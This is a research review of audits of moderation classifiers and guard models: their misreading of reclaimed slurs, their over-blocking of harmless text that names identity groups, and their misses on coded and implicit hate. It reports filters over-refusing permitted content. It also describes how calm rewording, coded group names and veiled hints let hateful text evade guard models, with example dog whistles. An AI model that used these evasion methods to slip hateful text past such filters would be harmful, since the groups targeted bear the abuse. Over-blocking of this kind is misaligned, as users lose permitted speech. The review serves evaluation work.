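In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran these posts through eight newer systems, with Perspective as a baseline. Four were built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and four were general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat).

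The task was to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Some of the systems can't output a written answer, so Chance and Chang converted their usual output into one of these labels. They counted a post as derogatory if ShieldGemma gave a probability of violation above 0.5, if Llama Guard classified the post as unsafe, or if WildGuard classified it as a harmful request. They then compared each system's labels with the majority label from the community raters.

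No system agreed well with the raters. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over all 300 posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The systems did best on "bitch" and worst on the n-word, for which nearly all had a negative kappa and the highest, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. The majority of raters considered about 59 percent of the posts reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

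Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 did about equally well, and Perspective ranked near the bottom. WildGuard was the least accurate because it flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as a harmful request.

Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, almost always as hate. Its policy defines hate as text that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, which a friendly use of a slur does not do. The policy would therefore have allowed many of these posts, but the model applied it incorrectly. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear because it explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group.

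OpenAI's scores for hate or harassment were raised for many posts that used reclaimed words, while its hate scores were close to zero for many posts that raters considered derogatory, especially those with "bitch".

### Adding definitions to the prompt

Many guard models take their policy from the prompt, so a developer might try to fix these errors by explaining reclaimed slurs there. Chance and Chang tested this with a second prompt that defined reclaimed use as expressing pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. For ShieldGemma, they added to its policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

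F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Gemma 2 benefited most consistently, correcting more answers than it newly got wrong for all three slurs. When Llama 3 and WildChat changed an answer, the new one was usually wrong.

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because it became more lenient. The average probability of a violation it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, an effect similar to raising the threshold.

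The definitions also changed the models' explanations. Models pointed to features such as emoji or a playful tone when the prompt had no definitions, but when it included them, the models repeated words from it, such as "camaraderie" and "identity", whichever answer they gave. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how a model justifies its decision more than how it decides.

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have been described as systems that developers can't steer through the prompt. That is surprising for Llama Guard, which Meta designed to let developers edit the policy. The result probably applies to Llama Guard's standard categories, and a developer who rewrote them might do better.

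### Limits of the test

The low agreement is at least partly due to missing information rather than poor judgement. Raters labelled reclamation on the assumption that the author belonged to the community, but only the second prompt told the models this. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from knowing the author's membership, and not from the definitions. A fairer test would add the two separately.

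The posts were also isolated messages written by people, while WildGuard was built for conversations between a user and a chatbot. A tweet isn't a request, so WildGuard's "harmful request" flag may mean little here. As an output filter, WildGuard would read the user's question and judge the chatbot's response, which Chance and Chang didn't test. They say their results show how well the systems transfer to social media, where platforms increasingly use them, and aren't evidence that the systems fail at their intended job.

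The results for OpenAI's moderation model have a further problem. *Lost in Moderation*, OpenAI's own guide, and Chance and Chang all describe the service's output as a set of confidence scores, but Chance and Chang also report written explanations from it. A service that returns only scores can't write explanations, so they may have come from another OpenAI model. Until the two researchers clarify this, it is safer to disregard the explanations and the gains from the second prompt. The hate and harassment scores are consistent with the documented service.

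These problems leave the exact ranking of the systems in doubt, as does the small number of posts. They don't explain why Llama Guard put friendly and hostile uses in the same category. That grouping fits the earlier HateCheck results, in which older classifiers got most reclaimed slurs wrong.

### Whether a model should use reclaimed words

People wrote all these posts, and some of them may have had a right to use the words they did. A language model belongs to no community, so one could argue that it should not use a reclaimed slur at all, and that it is correct to block one. Welbl and colleagues took this position in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

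The IYKYK ratings partly support this view. A chatbot that greets a user with the n-word is speaking as an outsider, and Perspective's high scores for that word were fairly close to what raters wanted for outsiders. But the six raters for the n-word agreed no better than chance on which outsiders' posts to report (an alpha of −0.06), so they had no shared rule that a developer could adopt.

The argument is much weaker for dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about when a language model should write African American English (AAE). Respondents tended to prefer standard English for formal tasks and were more open to AAE in casual ones, and many wanted to choose for themselves. Separately, 228 Black Americans rated text by three models that had been shown examples of AAE. These raters found the text about as authentic as transcripts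 of Black speakers and did not consider it mocking or offensive. The survey asked about dialect, not slurs, but it shows that a model's lack of group membership doesn't rule out all in-group language.

Even for slurs, the argument covers only what a model says in its own voice, and much of what people ask a model to write is in the voice of a character, an interviewee or a songwriter. A novelist may want dialogue between two gay friends who use the f-slur affectionately, a translator needs to keep an interviewee's own words, and someone writing about music has to quote the lyrics.

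Filters also flag harmless descriptions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a film whose most compelling characters include a "baby dyke", slang for a young or newly out lesbian. Automated filters flagged the sentence, but the human annotators would have kept it.

Output filters can block a user's own speech when a chatbot edits it. If a Black user asks a chatbot to fix the spelling in a text message to a friend, and the message contains the reclaimed n-word, a filter may block the corrected version. The user is still the author of that message, even though a model produced the final text.

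Models may change such a message before a filter checks it. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers gave six models the line "But I ain't doing no dishes" and compared two continuations. Five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, all six favoured standard English even when the preceding text was in AAE. An editing tool with the same preference could remove a user's dialect without blocking anything.

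A filter that reads only the output can't tell these cases from a chatbot's own use of a slur. A filter that also reads the request could check whether the word was already in the user's draft or source text, without asking about the user's identity, which the product can't verify. But this check wouldn't be enough on its own, because a user can also ask a chatbot to polish a racist message. The filter would still have to classify how the message uses the word, which the systems Chance and Chang tested did badly.

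## Harmless text about identity groups that gets blocked

A filter may block a text in standard English that contains no slur, just because the text names a group that often appears in abusive training examples. It could block a chatbot's explanation of Ramadan, biography of a gay politician or story about a deaf child.

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) measured how often filters block harmless text about identity groups. They were mainly interested in whose stories a filter would keep out of fiction and scripts written with AI.

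### The speech suppression ratio

The team ran about 568,000 texts through four moderation systems (Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation service, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and the original Llama Guard) and through Anthropic's Claude. Because Claude is a general-purpose model, they gave it a short prompt from Anthropic's developer examples that tells it to answer ALLOW or BLOCK.

The texts came from seven datasets. Four contain comments, tweets, forum posts, and the template sentences written by Dixon and colleagues. The team chose the other three to resemble text from generative AI use: OpenAI's published test data for its moderation model, film plots, and television synopses.

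Each text could belong to any of nine groups: men, women, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disability. Some datasets already had tags for these groups. In others, the team searched for group names, slang and slurs. In a check on Jigsaw's comments, this method matched human tags 93 to 99.8 percent of the time. For films and television, the team used Wikipedia categories and fan-made lists. For example, a film counted as about women if it passed the Bechdel test, which requires two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man.

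The speech suppression ratio compares a service's errors on one group with its errors on the whole dataset:

speech suppression ratio = false positive rate for the group ÷ false positive rate for the whole dataset

A ratio of 1 means the service wrongly flags the group's texts as often as any others, and a ratio of 2 means twice as often. On the three generative datasets combined, Claude's false positive rate was 0.08 overall and 0.247 for texts about men, a ratio of about 3 (2.96 before rounding).

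Google Cloud and Perspective return scores but don't flag texts. For these, the team took each harmless text's highest score in any category, then divided each group's median by the median for all harmless texts. This ratio is harder to interpret. For example, if a group's median score is 0.06 and the overall median is 0.02, the ratio is 3, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 might not block any additional texts.

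### Which groups the services over-blocked

The table shows the group with the highest ratio for each service. OpenAI appears twice because its service returns both flags and scores.

| Service | Based on | Comment datasets | Generative datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flags | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | Flags | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude | Flags | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
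| OpenAI | Scores | Non-Christian, 3.26 | Women, 1.88 |
| Google Cloud | Scores | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective | Scores | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

The overall false positive rates on the comment datasets were 0.2 for OpenAI, 0.2 for Llama Guard and 0.6 for Claude. On the generative datasets they were only 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08.

The overall rate of 0.6 for Claude must be a mistake, because multiplied by the ratio of 1.97, it would mean that Claude flagged 118 percent of the harmless comments about white people. In the largest comment dataset, Claude flagged about 63 percent of those comments, which implies an overall rate of about 0.3.

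A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more blocking. OpenAI's ratio of 5.05 for men means it wrongly flagged about 15 percent of texts about men, compared with 3 percent overall. Its ratio of 2.19 for comments about non-Christian religions means it wrongly flagged about 44 percent of them, compared with 20 percent of all comments.

The results for non-Christian religions were the most consistent. For the three services that return flags, the ratio was between 1.80 and 2.19 on comments and between 2.26 and 4.35 on the generative datasets. Proebsting and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the other group tags, text length and dataset type. A non-Christian tag multiplied the odds of a wrong flag by about three for OpenAI, nearly four for Claude and more than five for Llama Guard.

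Filters sometimes also over-block text about groups that aren't marginalised. On comments, all three services wrongly flagged text about white people about twice as often as average, and text about disability less often than average. For text about LGBT people, the rates were between 0.92 and 1.42 times the average.

This may be partly because people seldom name a majority group unless they are arguing about it. The team read 50 comments that OpenAI had flagged but the datasets had labelled harmless. Of these, 42 were about politics, and the team judged that 23 contained bias against a named group. Some of the flags may therefore have been correct, and the true error rates on comments are probably lower than reported.

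Another explanation for the high ratio for men is that nearly half of the generative texts about them came from OpenAI's test data, which is unusually difficult. The paper's counts imply that OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 14 percent of the harmless texts in that dataset, but well under 1 percent of the shortest television synopses. Even if the filter had treated texts about men the same as other texts from each source, the combined ratio for men would have been well above 1. Within OpenAI's test data, no group had a ratio above 4.22, and among film plots for teenagers or younger viewers, none was above 1.64.

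Perspective came closest to parity, with most of its ratios near 1. Because Jigsaw has worked on the problem for years, Proebsting and colleagues see this as a sign that other providers could reduce it too. But the parity is in median scores, and the paper doesn't show how many texts Perspective would have blocked at a typical threshold.

### Reasons for blocking

The services flagged different groups for different reasons, often in line with stereotypes. Text about disability was more likely than other text to be marked as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about sexual orientation, whether LGBT or straight, as sexual content. A filter that uses only the hate category will therefore tend to over-block text about non-Christian religions more than text about disability, though adding the self-harm category could change that.

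Google Cloud's service is a special case because some of its categories are topics, such as "Health", "Finance" and "Religion & Belief". A film plot about Buddhist monks should score highly for religion. Since the team used the highest score in any category, Google's ratio of 3.58 for non-Christian religions may partly reflect correct recognition of the topic. High topic scores would matter to a developer who blocked every text with a high score in any category, but not to one who used only the harm categories.

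### Film plots as a stand-in for chatbot output

The team used age ratings instead of hand labels to identify harmless film and television synopses. A synopsis counted as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or the episode TV-14 or lower, the team reasoning that a filter for adults and teenagers shouldn't block a summary of something teenagers may watch. Using ratings avoids the crowdworkers' biases described earlier, but it can't measure the miss rate, because a film for adults may have a harmless summary.

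People wrote these synopses for Wikipedia and two film databases, so the generative datasets aren't samples of chatbot output. They also contain few of the things people often ask chatbots for, such as advice, explanations and edits to their own messages.

Films also contain a lot of violence. The team sampled 50 wrongly flagged texts from the generative datasets for each classifier. Violence appeared in 29 of OpenAI's texts and 32 of Claude's, while targeted hate appeared in only one of OpenAI's and none of Claude's. A filter that blocked only hate might have let most of these texts through. For Llama Guard, 34 of the 50 texts had no sensitive content that the team could identify. Perspective gave one of its higher scores to a line about Peppa Pig and her brother dressing up as their parents.

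Proebsting and colleagues suggest that error rates were lower on these datasets because the texts were fluent and rarely inappropriate, which made them easier to classify. Most chatbot answers are also like this. If this explanation is right, the rates of 3 to 8 percent are a better guess for chatbots than the rates for comments, but only a test on real outputs could confirm this.

### Errors in both directions

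*Lost in Moderation* measures both types of error in five commercial services, using five million queries and four datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which contains no slur, profanity or open insult. A language model wrote much of ToxiGen. Each cell shows the false positive rate followed by the miss rate, in percent.

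| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Cloud | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

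The miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is doubtful because the paper also gives its accuracy there as 70.3 percent, which would require a miss rate of about 54 percent. Perspective may have done well on Civil Comments partly because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset.

All five services wrongly flagged at least 41 percent of the harmless posts in HateXplain. In that dataset, 85 percent of the sentences containing one of the neutral group names the researchers studied were hateful, an imbalance that misleads classifiers when it occurs in their training data.

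To find out which words caused the errors, the researchers hid words one at a time and in combination and recorded how the scores changed. Group names such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to false positives. For Google Cloud on ToxiGen, 26 of the top 50 words were group names. That service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

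### Description and counter-speech

The researchers hand-coded a sample of wrongly flagged texts by cause. Neutral sentences that the service apparently flagged just for naming a group accounted for 27 percent of the recorded causes for Microsoft, 15 percent for OpenAI and 6 percent for Perspective. Descriptive statements about groups accounted for 35 percent for Google Cloud and 12 percent for OpenAI. Chatbot answers often describe or explain things, so both kinds of text are common in them.

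Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, made up 6 to 9 percent of the causes for every service. It is hard to classify because it often repeats what it opposes. If a user asks how to reply to a relative who says that immigrants are criminals, a useful answer will probably state the claim before rebutting it. A classifier that relies on individual words will find the same group name and accusation in the rebuttal as in the original remark.

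Like the figures for dialect, these percentages are shares of each service's errors, not false positive rates.

### Swapping one group for another

Proebsting and colleagues got a cleaner comparison from the template sentences, which differ only in the group they name. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged none of the sentences about men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians or disabled people, probably because OpenAI had trained it on similar templates. But the training did not work for sexual orientation, where the ratio was 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for straight ones. Still, the filter wrongly flagged only 79 of about 7,400 harmless sentences with LGBT terms, or roughly 1 percent.

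Claude wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless template sentences about white people, five times its overall rate. Perspective's score ratios were further from parity on these template sentences than on real comments, at 3.60 for LGBT terms and 2.92 for disability terms.

*Lost in Moderation* swapped group names in these templates and in real posts from HateXplain, producing about 35,000 pairs of sentences. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the score in every service, but the size of the increase depended on the term. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, enough to move a sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than terms for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

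*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences by inserting 125 group names, including slurs, into the same phrases. Most were hateful, but 318,750 were positive ("All [group] are great people") and 60,000 were neutral. They compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

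Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02. Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1, and Mistral's scored praise of blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers higher than that. Fasching and Lelkes call these figures false positive rates, but they are average scores, so they don't measure how many sentences each system would have blocked.

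Some of the positive sentences aren't clearly harmless. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03. Many people would prefer Mistral's score. The systems also disagreed when a positive sentence named the group with an anti-Black slur. Claude's average scores for these sentences ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and OpenAI's from 0.018 to 0.142.

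The systems also scored hateful sentences differently. Mistral's service gave insults about Christians an average score of 0.970, while Perspective gave the same insults 0.588. For insults about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's averaged 0.417. A developer who switches providers could therefore change which texts users see without changing any written policy.

Not all of these differences are errors. Averaged over the systems, hateful sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.822, while the same sentences about interest groups such as animal rights activists scored 0.500. OpenAI's definition of hate excludes such interests, so under that definition sentences about these groups should score lower. The scales also differ. The general-purpose models rated each sentence from 1 to 10, while Perspective scored its toxicity. Human ratings would help show which system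 is closest to what people consider hateful. Fasching and Lelkes are now making that comparison, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### Equal treatment by a poor filter

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared the OpenAI, Perspective, Google Cloud and Clarifai classifiers. They used Jigsaw comments about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. For each attribute, they measured the difference between the share of comments flagged for the majority group and the share flagged for everyone else.

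All four services had their largest gaps on sexual orientation. OpenAI's gap was 13.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. For comments that mentioned both gender and sexual orientation, the gap on sexual orientation rose to 17.1 points, so testing one attribute at a time may understate the problem for some people.

These gaps are based on correct flags as well as wrong ones, so they may partly reflect real differences in how much abuse the comments contain. The speech suppression ratio avoids this problem by counting only harmless texts.

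By Achara and Chhabra's measure, Google Cloud was the fairest of the four services, close to a baseline that flagged comments at random. Yet it had the highest false positive rate on every dataset in *Lost in Moderation*. Both can be true because a filter that flags most comments about every group will have only small gaps between groups, so a provider could report equal treatment while blocking much harmless text. Achara and Chhabra found that Google's service flagged far more comments than the others, and suggest that its broad list of topics may be the reason.

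### Versions since replaced

Most of these audits tested systems that are now out of date. Achara and Chhabra used OpenAI's text-moderation-007, which OpenAI has since replaced with omni-moderation. *Lost in Moderation* also used an older OpenAI model, since its tests ended in August 2024 and the new model is dated September 2024. Proebsting and colleagues tested the first Llama Guard, and Meta has since released several more versions. Perspective closes at the end of 2026. *Lost in Moderation* also tested Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, which is a separate product from the filter that Azure now attaches to language models.

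Fasching and Lelkes tested omni-moderation, so their OpenAI moderation results are the most relevant to current users. Their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are less useful because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much newer models.

Audits from 2026 only partly fill the gap. Chance and Chang tested omni-moderation and three open guard models, but only on slurs. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares six general-purpose models with four guard models: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis. One of its examples is a harmless sentence by someone who found coming out to their parents both hard and freeing. Llama 3.1 and a small Mistral model flagged it, while Gemma 2 didn't. So the error persists in some general-purpose models, but one sentence can't show how common it is, and none of these three models is a dedicated filter.

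No 2026 audit appears to have measured false positive rates for each group on current commercial services. Proebsting and colleagues published their code and data, so other researchers could repeat the test on newer filters and add real chatbot answers.

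## Coded and implicit hate that gets through

A classifier that has learned to react to slurs and swear words tends to miss implicit hate, which contains neither. For example, a post might argue calmly that a minority brings crime to a town and let readers conclude that the group should go. A careful reader can recognise this hostility without special knowledge. Coded hate is a kind of implicit hate whose meaning depends on a term or symbol that insiders recognise.

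Some antisemites use "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish", a long-documented code. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", which most people would take as a complaint about worldly, well-travelled people. Such terms, which researchers call dog whistles, let a speaker address two audiences at once and deny the hostile meaning if anyone objects.

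### Why a classifier misses each kind

In the calm post about crime, words such as "town" and "crime" are common in harmless text, so they do little to raise the score. The minority's name may raise it, but it would do the same in a harmless sentence about that minority. The conclusion that makes the post hateful isn't in the text. A neural classifier can in principle learn that a combination of ordinary words is hostile, but only if its training data contains enough labelled examples. Developers who collect data by searching for known hateful words, as Davidson's team did, will find few such examples.

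The classifier also lacks the outside knowledge needed to recognise coded hate. Suppose 10 percent of the comments in a training set are hateful, and 1,000 comments contain "cosmopolitan", 20 of which use it as hateful code. Even if labellers spot all 20, only 2 percent of the comments with the word will be labelled hateful. A classifier that weighs each word separately will therefore treat "cosmopolitan" as a sign that a comment is harmless. Labellers who don't know the code will miss some of the 20, which strengthens this association.

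The developer could make the filter flag the word, but in this example 98 percent of the comments it then blocked would be harmless. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn against using their own list of dog whistles this way, because a term's innocent meaning is often the more common one. Some entries are ordinary words from African American English (AAE) or Yiddish that racists or antisemites have taken over, so a filter that blocked them would silence the groups it was meant to protect. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) therefore introduces a dataset of dog whistles in context, to help models tell the coded use of a word from the innocent one.

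Codes also change. A dog whistle works only while outsiders fail to notice it, so its users have a reason to replace it once it becomes well known. Before a classifier can learn the replacement, someone has to notice it, labellers have to mark examples, and the developer has to retrain and release the model. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025; not the similarly titled study of reclaimed slurs) quotes a linguist who says that the vocabulary of incels, an online community of men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners, develops at a rate that "almost escapes linguistic description". The paper doesn't measure how quickly this makes a classifier out of date. The delay can't explain failures on old codes such as "cosmopolitan", which is hard to classify because the word is ambiguous.

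### The Twitch audit

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) measured both types of error in AutoMod, the live-chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. They sent over 107,000 messages from four datasets into private streams, with the hate filters at their strictest setting.

Of the four datasets, Latent Hatred and ToxiGen are the main tests of implicit hate. Latent Hatred, also called the Implicit Hate Corpus, has about 6,000 implicitly hateful tweets from hate communities and their followers, labeled with the target and the implied meaning. ToxiGen has about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote them by imitating examples that people had selected. The other two datasets are SBIC, a set of social media posts, and DynaHate, which trained annotators wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers.

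| Dataset | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 93% | 2% |
| Latent Hatred | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged 41 percent of both the hateful and the harmless messages, which is no better than chance. On the two implicit-hate datasets, it let nearly everything through. Stricter settings barely helped. On Latent Hatred, AutoMod caught 5.3 percent of the hateful messages at the lowest active setting and 6.4 percent at the highest.

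The team had selected only hateful ToxiGen statements that another classifier scored at 0.8 or above, so a machine could recognise them, but AutoMod still missed 93 percent. The commercial services in *Lost in Moderation* also missed more hate in ToxiGen than in ordinary comments, though none missed as much as AutoMod.

To find out what AutoMod was reacting to, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive, slur-free SBIC messages that it had passed and replaced the name of the group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. These blocks were correct, since a slur makes a message worse, but the messages were already offensive without one. AutoMod also seemed to react to profanity. About 90 percent of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity, while 73 percent of the harmless DynaHate messages it blocked contained some.

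Relying on slurs to detect hate protects some groups better than others. Twitch apparently removed some messages with a list of banned words before they reached AutoMod. With the filter for race and religion switched off, this list accounted for 37 percent of the anti-Black hate that Twitch caught, but only 6 percent of the hate against Jews and 9 percent of the hate against Muslims. The n-word was by far the most common reason the list removed a message.

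AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that used sensitive words, though Twitch's rules allow such words in an empowering sense when the intent is clear. The team chose 20 sensitive terms that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5 percent at its strictest. The team picked terms that were likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't measure the false positive rate for educational messages in general. But this is one of the few tests of a deployed filter on model-generated text, which is what an output filter checks.

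AutoMod also appears to classify each message separately. In one test it blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones. A filter that works this way can't use the rest of a conversation to interpret coded language.

The audit is limited evidence about chatbots. AutoMod has to classify short messages almost instantly. Seven general-purpose language models did better on a sample of the same data when the team gave them Twitch's rules. The SBIC labels also record whether annotators found a post offensive, so some of the misses in that dataset may be crude jokes rather than hate.

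### Hostile arguments and guard models

Guard models can use more context, but they also have trouble with implicit hate. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested twelve systems on 4,745 hateful posts and three machine-written versions of each. The first version turns the post into a calm argument. The second also replaces the group's name with a coded reference, and the third hides the hostility behind disclaimers and hints without naming the group. The table shows the percentage of texts each system labelled as hate.

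| System | Original post | Calm argument | Coded group name | Veiled hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

Llama Guard caught most of the original posts but missed almost all of the veiled versions. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, did best on the veiled versions but still missed half of them. The guard models tested were small versions, and larger ones may do better.

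Unlike the other systems, Qwen3Guard flagged more texts with coded names than original posts. It may have recognised the codes or reacted to odd phrasing. The main test can't distinguish these explanations because it contains no harmless texts, so a system that flagged everything would score 100 percent.

Some of the texts that the systems appeared to miss may also not have been hateful. When three trained annotators checked a sample, a majority found hostility in 85 percent of the calm arguments, 76 percent of the texts with coded names and 64 percent of the veiled ones. But this can't explain the whole drop. Even if every veiled text that the systems flagged was among the 64 percent, the systems would on average have caught only about a third of the veiled texts that the annotators considered hateful.

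Su and colleagues tested whether the systems failed to recognise hostility or failed to work out the unstated conclusion. They gave three general-purpose models the missing step of the argument along with the text. For a calm post about crime, this step would be that the group harms the community. With the step added, Qwen3, a small model from Alibaba, labelled 92.4 percent of the veiled texts as hate, up from 23.0 percent. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hate but don't reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the added step is itself an open accusation against a group and the models may have reacted only to that.

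It is also unclear whether a filter should block such text at all. Detection was worst for texts about politics and social class, where hostility often takes the form of a policy proposal. A filter strict enough to catch every veiled attack on immigrants would probably also block some sincere arguments for lower immigration. Su and colleagues describe their texts as "policy-compliant", meaning that they avoid explicit violations such as slurs and threats. A filter that passes them may be applying its policy correctly, and the developer would then have to change the policy to catch more. But people can usually tell hostile texts from matched non-hostile ones. Annotators who saw a balanced mix of the two agreed with the intended label 85.7 percent of the time.

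### What language models know about dog whistles

If classifiers miss codes because they lack outside knowledge, a large language model might do better, since its training data includes articles that explain the codes. To test this, Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly from American politics and online forums, and asked GPT-3 what each one meant.

GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It gave a term's hidden meaning in 8.5 percent of its answers when the prompt neither defined a dog whistle nor hinted that the term had a secret meaning. The figure rose to 29.6 percent with the hint alone, 43.7 percent with the definition alone, and 54.3 percent with both. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of about 80 percent of the terms at least once across 12 versions of the prompt. So it had often learned the hidden meaning but rarely gave it unless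 the prompt mentioned dog whistles or secret meanings. A guard model may have the same weakness if its policy prohibits hate without mentioning coded terms.

GPT-3 did much better on terms from formal politics (56.0 percent) than on terms from informal online speech (29.4 percent). It was weakest on transphobic terms, many of which are recent. Both results fit the idea that models learn coded terms mainly from published explanations, though Mendelsohn and colleagues could not check this against the training data.

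They also put dog whistles, slurs and standard group names into 237 hateful sentence templates and scored the results with Perspective. The sentences with dog whistles had the lowest average scores for toxicity and for attacks on identity. Part of this drop is reasonable, because an insult aimed at "cosmopolitans" is more ambiguous than the same insult aimed at Jews. Sentences with slurs also had lower average scores than those with standard names, especially for antisemitic slurs. Perspective may not have classified some of the slurs as references to a group.

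Newer models recognize more coded language, but they still need help from the prompt. De Kock and colleagues tested whether seven open models could identify in-group language from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and from an incel forum. Sociologists who study these communities supplied the correct answers. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 of 64.4 percent for Stormfront and 80.0 percent for the incel forum. Incel terms were easier partly because many share the same few word parts, and without those terms the best F1 fell to 71.0 percent.

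Detailed instructions raised F1 by about 10 percentage points compared with a bare definition. Adding example posts made the models catch more in-group words but also wrongly flag more ordinary ones. The examples helped more clearly with explaining terms. Given ten posts, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 90.3 percent of the incel terms and 73.5 percent of the Stormfront terms. Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context.

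Members also use in-group vocabulary to discuss everyday subjects, so these scores don't measure hate detection directly. However, De Kock and colleagues found that further training on posts from the two forums improved separate hate-speech classifiers. Stormfront posts helped them detect hate against immigrants, and incel posts helped them detect hate against women. The researchers argue that removing toxic text from a model's training data, a common practice, may weaken its ability to recognise such language, and they suggest using separate models for writing text and for monitoring it. They didn't test the effect of removal by training one model with the toxic text and one without.

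Definitions also help models detect antisemitism, but not always. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn gave eight open models a written definition of antisemitism to apply as a policy. A prompt that guided the models' reasoning improved results for all eight.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model to classify reports of antisemitic incidents. Giving GPT-4o definitions raised its F1 for historical antisemitic tropes and symbols from 61.8 to 74.7 percent. But on one of the two collections of reports, it also lowered the share that GPT-4o recognised as antisemitic from 97.6 to 90.8 percent. With definitions, the Llama model wrongly labelled 13.4 percent of harmless reports about Jewish events as antisemitic, up from 1.6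 percent.

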